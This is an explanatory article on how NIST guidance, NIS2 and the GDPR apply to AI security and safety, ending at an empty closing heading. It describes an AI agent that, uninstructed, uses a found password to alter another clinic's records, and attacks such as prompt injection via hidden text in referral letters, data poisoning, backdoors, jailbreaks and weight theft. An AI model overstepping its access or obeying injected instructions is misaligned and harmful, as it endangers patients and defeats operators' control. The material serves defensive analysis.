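# AI Safety Requirements in Cybersecurity Frameworks: NIST Guidance, the NIS2 Directive and the GDPR

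## What cybersecurity frameworks are and whom they bind

A cybersecurity framework is an organised set of outcomes or measures for protecting computer systems. Some frameworks are voluntary guidance. The best known is the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Others are law. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations to manage the risks to their computer systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires almost any organisation that handles information about people in the EU to keep that information secure. The basic design of all three predates the widespread use of AI, and governments and standards bodies are now working out what each requires of an organisation that builds or runs an AI system.

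A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can read a file or locking an account after several wrong passwords. An audit checks that the controls exist and work. The auditor, who is usually independent of the people who run the system, reads the organisation's policies, interviews its staff and tests a sample of its machines. Auditing varies by framework, from none to yearly assessments on which government contracts depend.

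### The main instruments

NIST (2024) published the current version of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), 2.0, in February of that year for organisations of every size and sector. The first version, published ten years earlier, addressed critical infrastructure such as power grids. The CSF groups the results an organisation should aim for under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Govern covers strategy and responsibility, identify covers knowing one's systems and their risks, and the other four range from preventing an attack to repairing the damage. The functions are divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories, excluding those NIST has withdrawn. Companies use the CSF voluntarily, and NIST certifies nobody against it, but US federal agencies have had to use it since a 2017 executive order. The main text extends the functions to AI systems in a single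 sentence, and none of the subcategories mentions AI. A separate NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the subcategories to AI.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls. NIST added three entries to the current fifth revision in August 2025. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires US federal agencies, and contractors who run systems for them, to follow the catalogue. According to *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a guide from the compliance-software company SaltyCloud, Congress requires security by statute, NIST supplies the controls, agencies put them in place, and each agency's inspector general audits the result every year. Anyone else may use the catalogue freely.

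NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress directed NIST to produce the framework, but following it is voluntary. It covers the many ways an AI system can harm people or organisations, including through unfair or unreliable results, and treats security as one of several qualities of a trustworthy system.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running an information security programme, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition dates from 2022. The standard is voluntary, but customers often write it into contracts. To be certified, an organisation must pass an audit by an outside certification body, then further audits to keep the certificate.

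NIS2 is the short name of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). A directive binds the member states, which must each turn it into national law. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies* gives October 2024 as the deadline, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify compliance. The national laws bind medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors that NIS2 lists, along with some organisations of any size, such as those that run internet domain registries. NIS2 classifies these organisations as essential or important entities, and national authorities supervise the essential ones more strictly.

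The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Because it is a regulation, it binds organisations directly, without national laws to implement it. It covers those who decide why and how to use personal data and those who handle the data on their behalf. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

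The EU AI Act, also a regulation, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. They fall mainly on companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them, and they increase with the risk of the use. The duties include cybersecurity for high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models.

Several of these frameworks often apply to the same organisation. A large EU hospital that uses AI to help run its clinics, for example, falls under NIS2 because of its sector and size, the GDPR because it holds patients' records, and the AI Act because it uses an AI system. An insurer or research partner might also require an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and the hospital's security staff might choose to organise their work by the CSF. NIS2 expressly leaves the GDPR in force, so complying with one does not exempt the hospital from the other.

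### One requirement in three forms

Suppose the hospital's system is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. It reads referral letters and books appointments, so it needs the appointment calendar but not every patient's psychiatric notes. The CSF, SP 800-53 and NIS2 all support limiting its access, but each puts the requirement in a different form.

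The CSF states it as an outcome. Subcategory PR.AA-05 describes an organisation that sets access permissions in a policy, enforces them and reviews them. The permissions should follow least privilege, which gives each user only the access that the job needs, and separation of duties, which prevents any one person from carrying out a sensitive task alone. NIST warns that the outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform". The hospital could achieve this outcome by giving the agent its own restricted account, by placing a filter between the agent and the records system, or by keeping the notes on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

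In SP 800-53 the same requirement is a control, AC-06. Its wording appears in the *Rev5 Control Guidance* from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. AC-06 requires the organisation to allow only the access that users, or "processes acting on behalf of users", need for their assigned tasks. The quoted phrase fits an AI agent acting for the hospital's staff. A companion entry, AC-06(07), requires the organisation to review privileges and remove those it no longer needs, but lets it set how often and for which roles. Once the hospital has set these, an auditor can test whether it follows them. If the policy requires a review every 90 days, for example, the auditor can ask for the last four reviews and check whether anyone removed permissions the agent had stopped using. FedRAMP requires AC-06 for two of the three classes of cloud service in its baselines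 and calls for a new assessment of it every year.

NIS2 makes limiting access a legal duty. Article 21 requires essential and important entities to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against the risks to their systems, and these must cover, among other things, access control policies. The article does not mention least privilege or set an interval for access reviews. A national authority, and ultimately a court, judges whether an entity such as a hospital did enough, often after something has gone wrong, and the entity may have to pay a fine if it did not.

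In practice an organisation uses the three together. The hospital can adopt AC-06 to achieve PR.AA-05, and later show the authority its review records as evidence that its measures were appropriate. This evidence is not conclusive, because the authority could accept that the hospital applied the control exactly as written and still find it too weak for an agent that can open thousands of files in an hour.

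### "AI" and "SI" in American documents

Readers of the NIST documents will find two names for the same technology. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier documents remain unchanged unless Congress or an agency changes them separately.

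The order defines "superintelligence" (SI) using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which NIST quotes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. A spam filter is therefore "SI". The term is easy to misread because in the technology industry it usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. "Superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" may still come to mean different things in law, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* (2026).

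NIST has renamed its current projects but not its earlier publications. On 20 October 2026, for example, its project on "Securing AI Systems" became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, while the drafts already in circulation kept their old titles. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one type of system. The AI Risk Management Framework also keeps its name. Other agencies mix the terms. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The abbreviation "SI" may also confuse readers of SP 800-53, where it has long been the code for the system and information integrity family of controls. Control SI-02, for example, covers repairing software flaws in any computer system, with or without AI.

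### What there is to protect in an AI system

An AI system has parts that older software lacks. Training data is the text, images or records from which a developer makes the model. The model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Prompts are the model's input during use: standing instructions from the people who set it up, the user's request, and any document the system adds, such as a referral letter. The connected tools are the programs the model can operate, which for the hospital's agent are the calendar and perhaps email. The agent software is ordinary code around the model that passes its output to the tools, feeds the results back, keeps notes from earlier steps, and stops or calls a person when the rules require it.

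NIST's overlay project has much the same scope. It lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components to secure, and it treats single agents and groups of agents as separate cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides such systems more finely, into eight layers, one of which is the agent's memory. It also lists four kinds of permission that an agent can hold: to read data, draw inferences from it, use tools, and take actions. According to the paper, ordinary access control deals only with the first. For example, a hospital that restricts which files its agent can open still has to decide whether the agent may cancel a patient's operation.

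One organisation seldom holds all the parts of an AI system. If the hospital rents a model over the internet, the developer keeps the training data and the weights, and the hospital looks after its own prompts, tools and agent software. If the hospital downloads a model with published weights, it runs the model on its own servers and must protect its copy from tampering. A law that binds the hospital may therefore apply to some parts directly and to others only through its contracts with suppliers. Ten of the CSF's 106 subcategories concern suppliers, including one on writing security requirements into contracts.

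Security traditionally means preserving three properties of each of these parts. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can see the information. If a thief copies a developer's unpublished weights, confidentiality fails, and the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The CSF calls for protecting data at rest, in transit and in use. Weights pass through all three states, because they are stored on disk, sent between machines, and held in a chip's memory while the model is running.

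Integrity means that nobody has altered the information or the system without permission. An attacker can break a fraud detector's integrity by adding false records to its training data so that it learns to approve certain payments. The bank may not notice for months because the detector still handles other payments normally. Availability means that the system works when people need it. If someone floods the hospital's agent with long requests until it stops responding, it can't book appointments, even though no data has leaked or changed.

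NIS2 adds authenticity, the assurance that data or a service comes from its claimed source. Authenticity matters when an organisation downloads a model, because a criminal can publish an altered copy under a well-known developer's name.

A single attack can break more than one property. Suppose a referral letter contains a hidden instruction for the agent to email a patient's file to an outside address, an attack that security specialists call prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the attacker has corrupted its instructions, a failure of integrity, and obtained the file, a failure of confidentiality. But the agent can also do harm with all of these properties intact. For example, it might misread a genuine letter and cancel the wrong patient's operation.

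## AI security and AI safety: where they differ and where they overlap

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its users from people who attack or misuse it. AI safety means preventing harm from what an AI system itself does, whether or not anyone attacked it. For the hospital's booking agent, security includes keeping outsiders away from the patient files, and safety includes stopping the agent from cancelling the wrong patient's operation. The two overlap when, for example, an attacker tricks the agent into cancelling that operation, which is both a security failure and a safety failure.

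Official definitions of security and safety vary in detail. According to *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, NIST defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to damage a system. It considers a system safe if, under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. An international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety frameworks work only once a society has settled how much risk it will accept.

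Some writers use "safety" much more broadly. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 includes malicious use among safety risks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that some researchers treat security as a branch of safety, while others do the reverse. It adds that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both. It also warns that academics might call for "AI safety" rules with attacks in mind, while policymakers used to the narrower meaning write rules that leave attacks out. The confusion is older than today's AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

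### Three ways to draw the line

One way to separate AI security from AI safety is to ask whether someone caused a failure on purpose. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts their definitions.

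Lin and colleagues explain why the difference matters with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. Noise and attackers can both alter the message, but they call for different defences. To detect changes caused by noise, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. This doesn't work against an attacker, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To let the receiver detect tampering, the sender has to compute the number with a secret key that only the two of them hold.

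Accidents and attacks also require different mathematics. Qi and colleagues describe work on accidents as minimising the expected loss over the inputs a system normally receives, which developers can estimate from past data. Against an attacker, developers try to minimise the maximum loss, because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose an odd phrase makes the hospital's agent delete a booking, and one referral letter in a million contains it. At 1,000 letters a day, the hospital would receive the phrase by chance about once every three years, but an attacker who knows the phrase could put it in every letter they send.

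The adversary test depends on knowing what someone intended, which is often unclear. Qi and colleagues point to people who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Under the test, the same rule can also be either a security or a safety requirement, depending on which risk one has in mind. For example, a shop might require human approval before its AI agent refunds more than $50. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that either a fraudster or an honest mistake could break such a rule.

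Safety engineers usually distinguish the two by the direction of the harm. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two, takes the same contrast from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The US government has adopted a version of it in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency. In that guidance, an AI system is the source of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both, depending on what one counts as the system.

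Security and safety can also be distinguished by who is harmed. Under this test, harm to the organisation that runs the system is a security matter, and harm to patients, customers or strangers is a safety matter. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) draws a related contrast based on who sets the standard. The owner of a system writes the policy that security enforces, while society decides how much risk counts as safe. In Singhal's example, a gun is secure if only its owner can open the safe that holds it, but whether people are safe from being shot depends on the laws, training and norms that govern gun owners.

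People do not always reserve "security" for harm to a system's owner and "safety" for harm to others. When a thief copies patient records, the patients may suffer more than the hospital, yet hospitals and lawmakers call the theft a security breach.

### Seven cases

The table applies the tests to seven failures. Each cell gives the answer and then the label that follows from it.

| Case | Is there an adversary? | Is the system the target or the source of harm? | Who is harmed? |
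|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data: criminals teach a bank's fraud detector to approve their payments | Yes: security | Target, then source: both | The bank: security |
| Prompt injection: hidden text in a letter makes the hospital's agent email out a patient's file | Yes: security | Target, then source: both | The patient: safety |
| Jailbreak: a user coaxes dangerous instructions out of a chatbot | Yes, the user: security | Source, and arguably target: disputed | Third parties: safety |
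| Invented citation: a law firm's AI system makes up a case, and a lawyer cites it in court | No: safety | Source: safety | The firm and its client: both |
| Biased classifier: an employer's screening model wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group | No: safety | Source: safety | The applicants: safety |
| Decay: the bank's fraud detector misses more fraud as customers change how they pay | No: safety | Source: safety | The bank: security |
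| Agent exceeds its task: the hospital's agent, uninstructed, uses a password it found to change records at another clinic | No outsider: safety | Source for the hospital, target for the clinic: both | The clinic and its patients: safety |

The biased classifier is the only case that every test labels the same way. Even in this case, Lin and colleagues note that an adversary who can predict a model's biases may exploit them.

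The two fraud detector cases look the same to the bank, because in both the detector approves payments it should block and the bank loses money. The adversary test distinguishes them, but the bank can apply it only after finding the cause, which it needs to do anyway because the remedies differ. Retraining on recent data should help a detector that has decayed, but it won't help if criminals are still inserting false records into that data. The distinction is not always clear, since fraudsters can also reduce the detector's accuracy by changing their methods to get past it, without tampering with the system.

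Prompt injection involves an attacker, yet OpenAI treats some cases as a safety problem. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), rewards outside researchers for reporting problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together and can move them between the safety and security bounties, which suggests that the company does not expect every report to fit clearly into one category.

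The dispute over jailbreaks is about what counts as harm to a system. Qi and colleagues describe critics who consider jailbreaks unimportant because the bomb-making advice they produce is too naive to be useful. A security researcher can reply that the guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse such requests) are part of the system, so bypassing them breaks its integrity however useful the advice is. The critics' point dates from 2024 and weakens as models become more capable, but the reply does not depend on their capability.

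AI companies' disclosure policies don't follow the adversary test closely either. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI companies and their policies on which flaws outsiders may report. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope in 90% of cases, prompt injection in 71%, harmful output in 45%, jailbreaks in 27% and hallucination (invented facts) in 17%. These shares exclude the 36% of companies that have no disclosure policy. Jailbreaks rank near the bottom although they involve an adversary. The owner-or-others test fits the ranking better, because a company whose model is copied is itself the victim, whereas jailbreaks and invented facts mostly hurt other people.

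Invented citations involve no attack, and a better model would make fewer of them. But a lawyer who relies on one without checking it is also partly at fault. Qi and colleagues class such unchecked trust in a system as overreliance and count preventing it as part of safe operation, so safety in this sense includes training the firm's staff.

An agent that exceeds its task is the hardest case because the only possible adversary is the agent itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) does not count the agent as an adversary, since it limits security to malicious actors "other than the model itself". NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish attackers from agents, and if an agent acts on an injected prompt, they treat its actions as instructed. For the clinic whose records the agent changed, however, the event is an intrusion like any other, and the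 agencies accept that a control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident elsewhere. Singhal sees the clinic's position differently, because an agent "goes rogue" only in relation to limits that its developer or operator has written, and another company's policy might permit the same action. Singhal therefore counts keeping an agent within those limits as security, but not as proof that the people affected are safe.

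### The argument for putting safety into security frameworks

Since so many failures involve both safety and security, organisations might handle them together by adding safety requirements to the security frameworks they already follow. The argument for this starts from the premise that AI systems are information systems, so frameworks for information systems already apply to them. Security programmes also have budgets, audits and legal force, which a new safety programme would have to acquire. Many safeguards reduce accidents as well as attacks. Integration should therefore be cheaper and faster than building a separate regime.

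Spring and Bawa argue that AI is ordinary software in the respects that matter for testing. Software could kill people long before machine learning was common. In 1986, several people died because the program controlling the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, often unpredictably. Makers of automated brakes already test how their software handles slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Ordinary software can also be unpredictable. In 2021, an attacker could take control of a machine running NGINX, a popular web server, by changing a byte or so of the data sent to it. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI evaluation needs some adaptation, but not a drastically different approach.

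Critics object that the failures of AI models are statistical. Khlaaf argues that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), therefore do not transfer to models. Khlaaf describes race conditions as systematic faults, which have a definite cause in the design that an engineer can remove once it is found. If the hospital's agent misreads one letter in 500, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The hospital can change the agent's instructions or switch models, measure the new error rate, and decide whether it is low enough.

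Spring and Bawa's comparison applies better to testing than to repair. Repeated trials and stress tests suit both kinds of system. But security staff are used to checking whether someone has fixed a flaw, and with a model they would often have to judge how much failure to accept.

The premise about budgets and legal force is easier to establish, given the yearly audits of US agencies and the fines under NIS2. But a security programme mainly protects the assets of the organisation that pays for it. An auditor could confirm that nobody had stolen or altered a hospital's triage model without examining whether the model underrates the pain of some groups of patients. Piao and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared company policies with 320 recorded AI incidents. The policies dealt mostly with technical vulnerabilities, while most of the public incidents concerned harmful or false content.

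Supporters of integration can reply that legislators are free to write outsiders' interests into security law and have done so. The GDPR requires organisations to secure personal data to protect the people the data describes, and NIS2 exists largely because the public depends on hospitals and power companies. This is a good answer for the harms a law covers, but it does not give an auditor grounds to examine the triage model's errors unless the law or framework extends to them.

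The premise that security and safety share safeguards has the most direct support. Restricting the booking agent to the calendar limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has misunderstood a letter. NIST, NSA and CISA build on this overlap. They cite PR.AA-05, the CSF outcome on access permissions, for their advice to limit an agent's access, and the outcome on containing incidents for their advice to have a quick way of stopping an agent. The fit is incomplete, because they cite no CSF outcome for their advice to give agents instructions that clearly set out the task and its limits.

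Some safeguards improve either security or safety at the expense of the other. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. Qi and colleagues report that this makes the model harder to attack but can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a diagnostic model could resist tampering better but be wrong about patients more often. A security team might also reject an inexpensive filter because a determined attacker can get around it, even though the filter would prevent many accidents.

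Recognising such trade-offs takes expertise that security teams may lack. They commonly use threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and score flaws with schemes such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Khlaaf argues that neither method is suited to measuring the harm a system does to others. Safety engineers instead list hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm, including those that arise when the system works as specified. They then rate the likelihood and severity of each.

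Lin and colleagues would address the shortage with mixed teams of security specialists, safety engineers, ethicists and lawyers. Khlaaf would go further and reverse the arrangement, placing threat modelling inside a broader safety assessment, since a threat is one kind of hazard. Khlaaf's ordering is more logical, because a list of attacks leaves out most accidents. But it gives up part of the practical advantage of working through security, which has the existing audits and legal powers.

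Spring and Bawa expect integration to save time and resources by sparing companies a parallel testing process, but they give no figures. Their critics worry more that if safety enters through security audits, organisations may come to treat it as whatever an auditor can check. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that using borrowed safety terms without the rigour behind them can give an appearance of compliance, leading officials to approve systems with only a "veneer of safety". Established safety engineering often sets numerical requirements. For example, a protective function rated at Safety Integrity Level 2 may fail on at most 1% of the occasions when it is needed, and one at Level 3 on at most 0.1%. The hospital's agent could pass its audit, with records showing that staff reviewed its permissions every 90 days, even if nobody had set a limit on wrongly cancelled operations.

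Qi and colleagues propose stating safety and security as separate aims within the same risk management, so that neither can replace the other. Companies have started to write frameworks of this kind. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the two terms separately and covers both in one scheme, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, examines how security affects users' safety. Keeping the fields apart also has drawbacks. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, with none of those five referring to attacks on AI.

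Medical devices offer a precedent, although in that case security was added to a safety regime rather than the reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices. According to Qi and colleagues, it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The regulator did not need a separate regime, which favours integration. But the general duty to manage risk had not been enough to ensure that manufacturers addressed cybersecurity, and the legal requirement came eight years after the guidance.

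## Which AI risks existing security controls cover and which they miss

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit. Security teams expect to be able to locate it, score its severity, patch it and retest the system. Suppose a hospital's booking website crashes when someone enters a very long patient number. A programmer can find the faulty line of code and work out which versions contain it. The vendor publishes the flaw under a shared reference number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue and releases a corrected version. The hospital installs it, and a tester enters the long number again to confirm that the website stays up. Both the CSF and SP 800-53 assume this routine. CSF outcome ID.RA-01 concerns finding and recording vulnerabilities, and SP 800-53 control SI-02 requires organisations to correct flaws and test the corrections.

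### Flaws that a model has learned

A flaw that a model has learned often meets none of the four conditions. If an odd phrase in a referral letter makes the hospital's agent delete a booking, a programmer won't find a faulty line of code, because the cause lies in the same weights that produce the agent's correct decisions. A tester can record the phrase, but other wordings may have the same effect.

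AI vulnerabilities are also difficult to score. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems* (2024) explains that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability into a score out of 10. Version 3.1 rates attack complexity, one of the factors, as either low or high. An attack that succeeds against a model once in 20 attempts fits neither rating well, especially if the attacker can automate the attempts. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) attributes the gaps in CVSS to the way AI systems learn and depend on data, and proposes a separate severity assessment for these systems. *CORTEX* (2025) still found no comprehensive framework that both classified technical AI vulnerabilities and scored them reproducibly.

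The developer can patch the flaw by retraining the model or putting a filter in front of it. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so it may introduce new errors. A filter blocks only the wordings it detects. A hospital that rents the model can't retrain it unless the developer offers that service.

Retesting the agent gives a statistical result, whereas retesting the booking website gave a yes or no. If the agent handles 299 test letters without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such letters. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence level, the hospital would need about 30,000 letters without an error. Even then, the result applies only to letters like those tested, and an attacker will write a different kind.

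*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes security vulnerabilities, particularly to prompt injection, as typically inherent in current general-purpose models. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Under that approach, security teams treat a patch as provisional and keep testing after they install it.

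The software around a model still has ordinary vulnerabilities, and the usual security processes work for them. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CVE-2023-6975, a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine learning projects. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.8 and let attackers write files to locations that should have been off limits to them.

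### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Its index gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, which includes hidden text in a referral letter. The index lists this attack under three attacker goals: disrupting a service, corrupting its results and extracting private information. Vassilev says the codes allow precise references and should help companies build products that check compliance.

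On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the taxonomy's next edition (Hamin et al., 2026), with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST's announcement, the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index for them. A hospital that uses both a diagnostic model and a booking agent could look up the agent's risks separately. The taxonomy also describes mitigations and their limits, but it is voluntary guidance on attacks and does not replace a catalogue of controls.

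The table lists six common risks, their codes in the 2025 edition, and the parts of the CSF and SP 800-53 that apply to them most directly.

| Risk | NIST attack code | CSF 2.0 outcomes | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | NISTAML.031 for copying a model through queries; none for stealing the file | PR.AA-05 (access permissions); PR.DS-01, PR.DS-02 and PR.DS-10 (data at rest, in transit and in use) | AC-06 (least privilege); SC-07 (boundary protection); SC-28 (stored information) |
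| Compromised models or libraries | NISTAML.051 | GV.SC-05 (supplier contracts); ID.RA-09 (authenticity and integrity before use) | SR-04 (provenance); SI-07 (integrity checks) |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 and several variants | PR.DS-01; ID.AM-07 (data inventories) | AC-06; SI-07 |
| Inputs crafted to fool a model | NISTAML.022 and NISTAML.025 | ID.RA-01; DE.CM-09 (monitoring of software and data) | SI-10 (input validation); CA-08 (penetration testing) |
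| Prompt injection | NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.018 | PR.AA-05; DE.CM-09 | AC-04 (information flow); AC-06; SC-07; SI-10 |
| Staff using unapproved AI tools | None | ID.AM-04 (inventory of suppliers' services); DE.CM-03 (monitoring of staff's technology use) | AC-20 (use of external systems); CM-11 (user-installed software) |

### Stolen weights and compromised suppliers

Existing controls deal best with theft of a model's weights, because the weights are a file. An attacker might log in with a stolen password, bribe an employee or break into the servers that run the model. A developer can protect the weights as any company protects a trade secret, by giving access to few people and programs, encrypting the stored copies and restricting what leaves the network. A large file also takes longer to steal. If the weights take up a terabyte and the connection out of the building carries 10 megabits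 a second, copying them takes about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

The chips that run a model normally need the decrypted weights, so encrypting the stored file does not protect a copy in use. The frameworks also do not specify how strong the protection should be. SP 800-53 has stricter baselines for systems whose failure would do more damage, but these are not defined by which attackers the system should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer could pass an audit against SP 800-53 without knowing which of these attackers it can keep out.

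An attacker can also copy a model without access to its file, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Access controls permit this because each question comes from a customer with a valid account. Limiting the number of questions slows the attacker but also inconveniences legitimate customers who use the model heavily.

Many organisations never train a model and are more exposed through the models and libraries they obtain from others. An attacker can insert malicious code into a library or model file, and the code runs when someone loads the file. A digital signature lets an organisation confirm that a file is the one the supplier published, and a scanner can look for known malicious code. ID.RA-09 and SI-07 cover these kinds of checks, and GV.SC-05 supports requiring them in contracts.

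These checks do not establish that the supplier's own model is sound. An attacker may have tampered with the model during training to add a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The supplier would then unknowingly sign the compromised model, and a scanner would find nothing because the backdoor is a pattern in the weights, not malicious code. If the hospital rents a model over the internet, it has no file to check, and the supplier may replace the model at any time. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) similarly describes NIST's supply chain guidance and ISO/IEC 27001's supplier controls as designed for buying software, not for querying a model that someone else runs.

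### Poisoned data and deceptive inputs

Integrity controls work well against data poisoning if the attacker has to break in to change the training examples. A bank that limits who can write to its training data and regularly compares the data with a protected record of its contents should detect false entries that an intruder has added.

However, criminals may be able to poison the data without breaking in. They could make hundreds of small payments that resemble a fraud they are planning and leave them undisputed, so that the bank labels them legitimate and trains its fraud detector on them. Each record accurately describes a payment, was stored by an authorised program and has not been altered since, so the integrity controls would preserve the poisoned data. An inventory that records where data came from (ID.AM-07) can help the bank trace the damage afterwards. Besides restoring a backup,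 the bank must work out when the poisoning began and retrain the detector.

Attackers can also alter a model's input without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which altered stop signs were classified as speed limit signs and glasses caused a recognition system to misidentify the people wearing them. The attacker looks for a change that people overlook or consider harmless but that makes the model put the input in a different category. Attackers can carry out some versions of the attack without knowing the model's internals, as long as they can send it inputs and observe the results.

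SI-10 requires organisations to check that inputs are valid, for example in length, format and range. A photograph of an altered stop sign passes this check because it is a valid photograph. Penetration testing under CA-08 can reveal particular images that fool the model, and monitoring may catch an attacker who sends thousands of nearly identical images while searching for a weakness. Another SP 800-53 control, SI-22, covers switching to a different source of information when the main one is corrupted or unavailable. A car could fall back on a map of speed limits. But the switch happens only after the camera's error is detected, and the attacker has designed the image so that the system doesn't detect it.

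### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Databases had a comparable problem when attackers typed commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never executes the contents. Current models have no equally firm separation. If a model books appointments from referral letters, for example, developers can label the letters as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in them, but the model still has to read the letters and may follow those instructions anyway.

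Input validation does little to stop malicious instructions, because they can be written in ordinary English. Access control limits the damage but does not prevent the attack, because it normally checks who is making a request, and a hijacked agent makes requests under its own valid account. If the agent may read patient files and send email, an attacker who controls its instructions can make it email those files.

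AC-04, which restricts where information may flow, offers better protection. The hospital could let the agent read outside letters and patient files but send messages only to addresses already in the hospital's records. An injected instruction to email a file to a stranger would then fail even if the agent tried to follow it. However, the agent could no longer reply to a new clinic, and the restriction would not prevent harm within the permitted flows, such as a false appointment sent to a real patient.

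### Staff using unapproved AI tools

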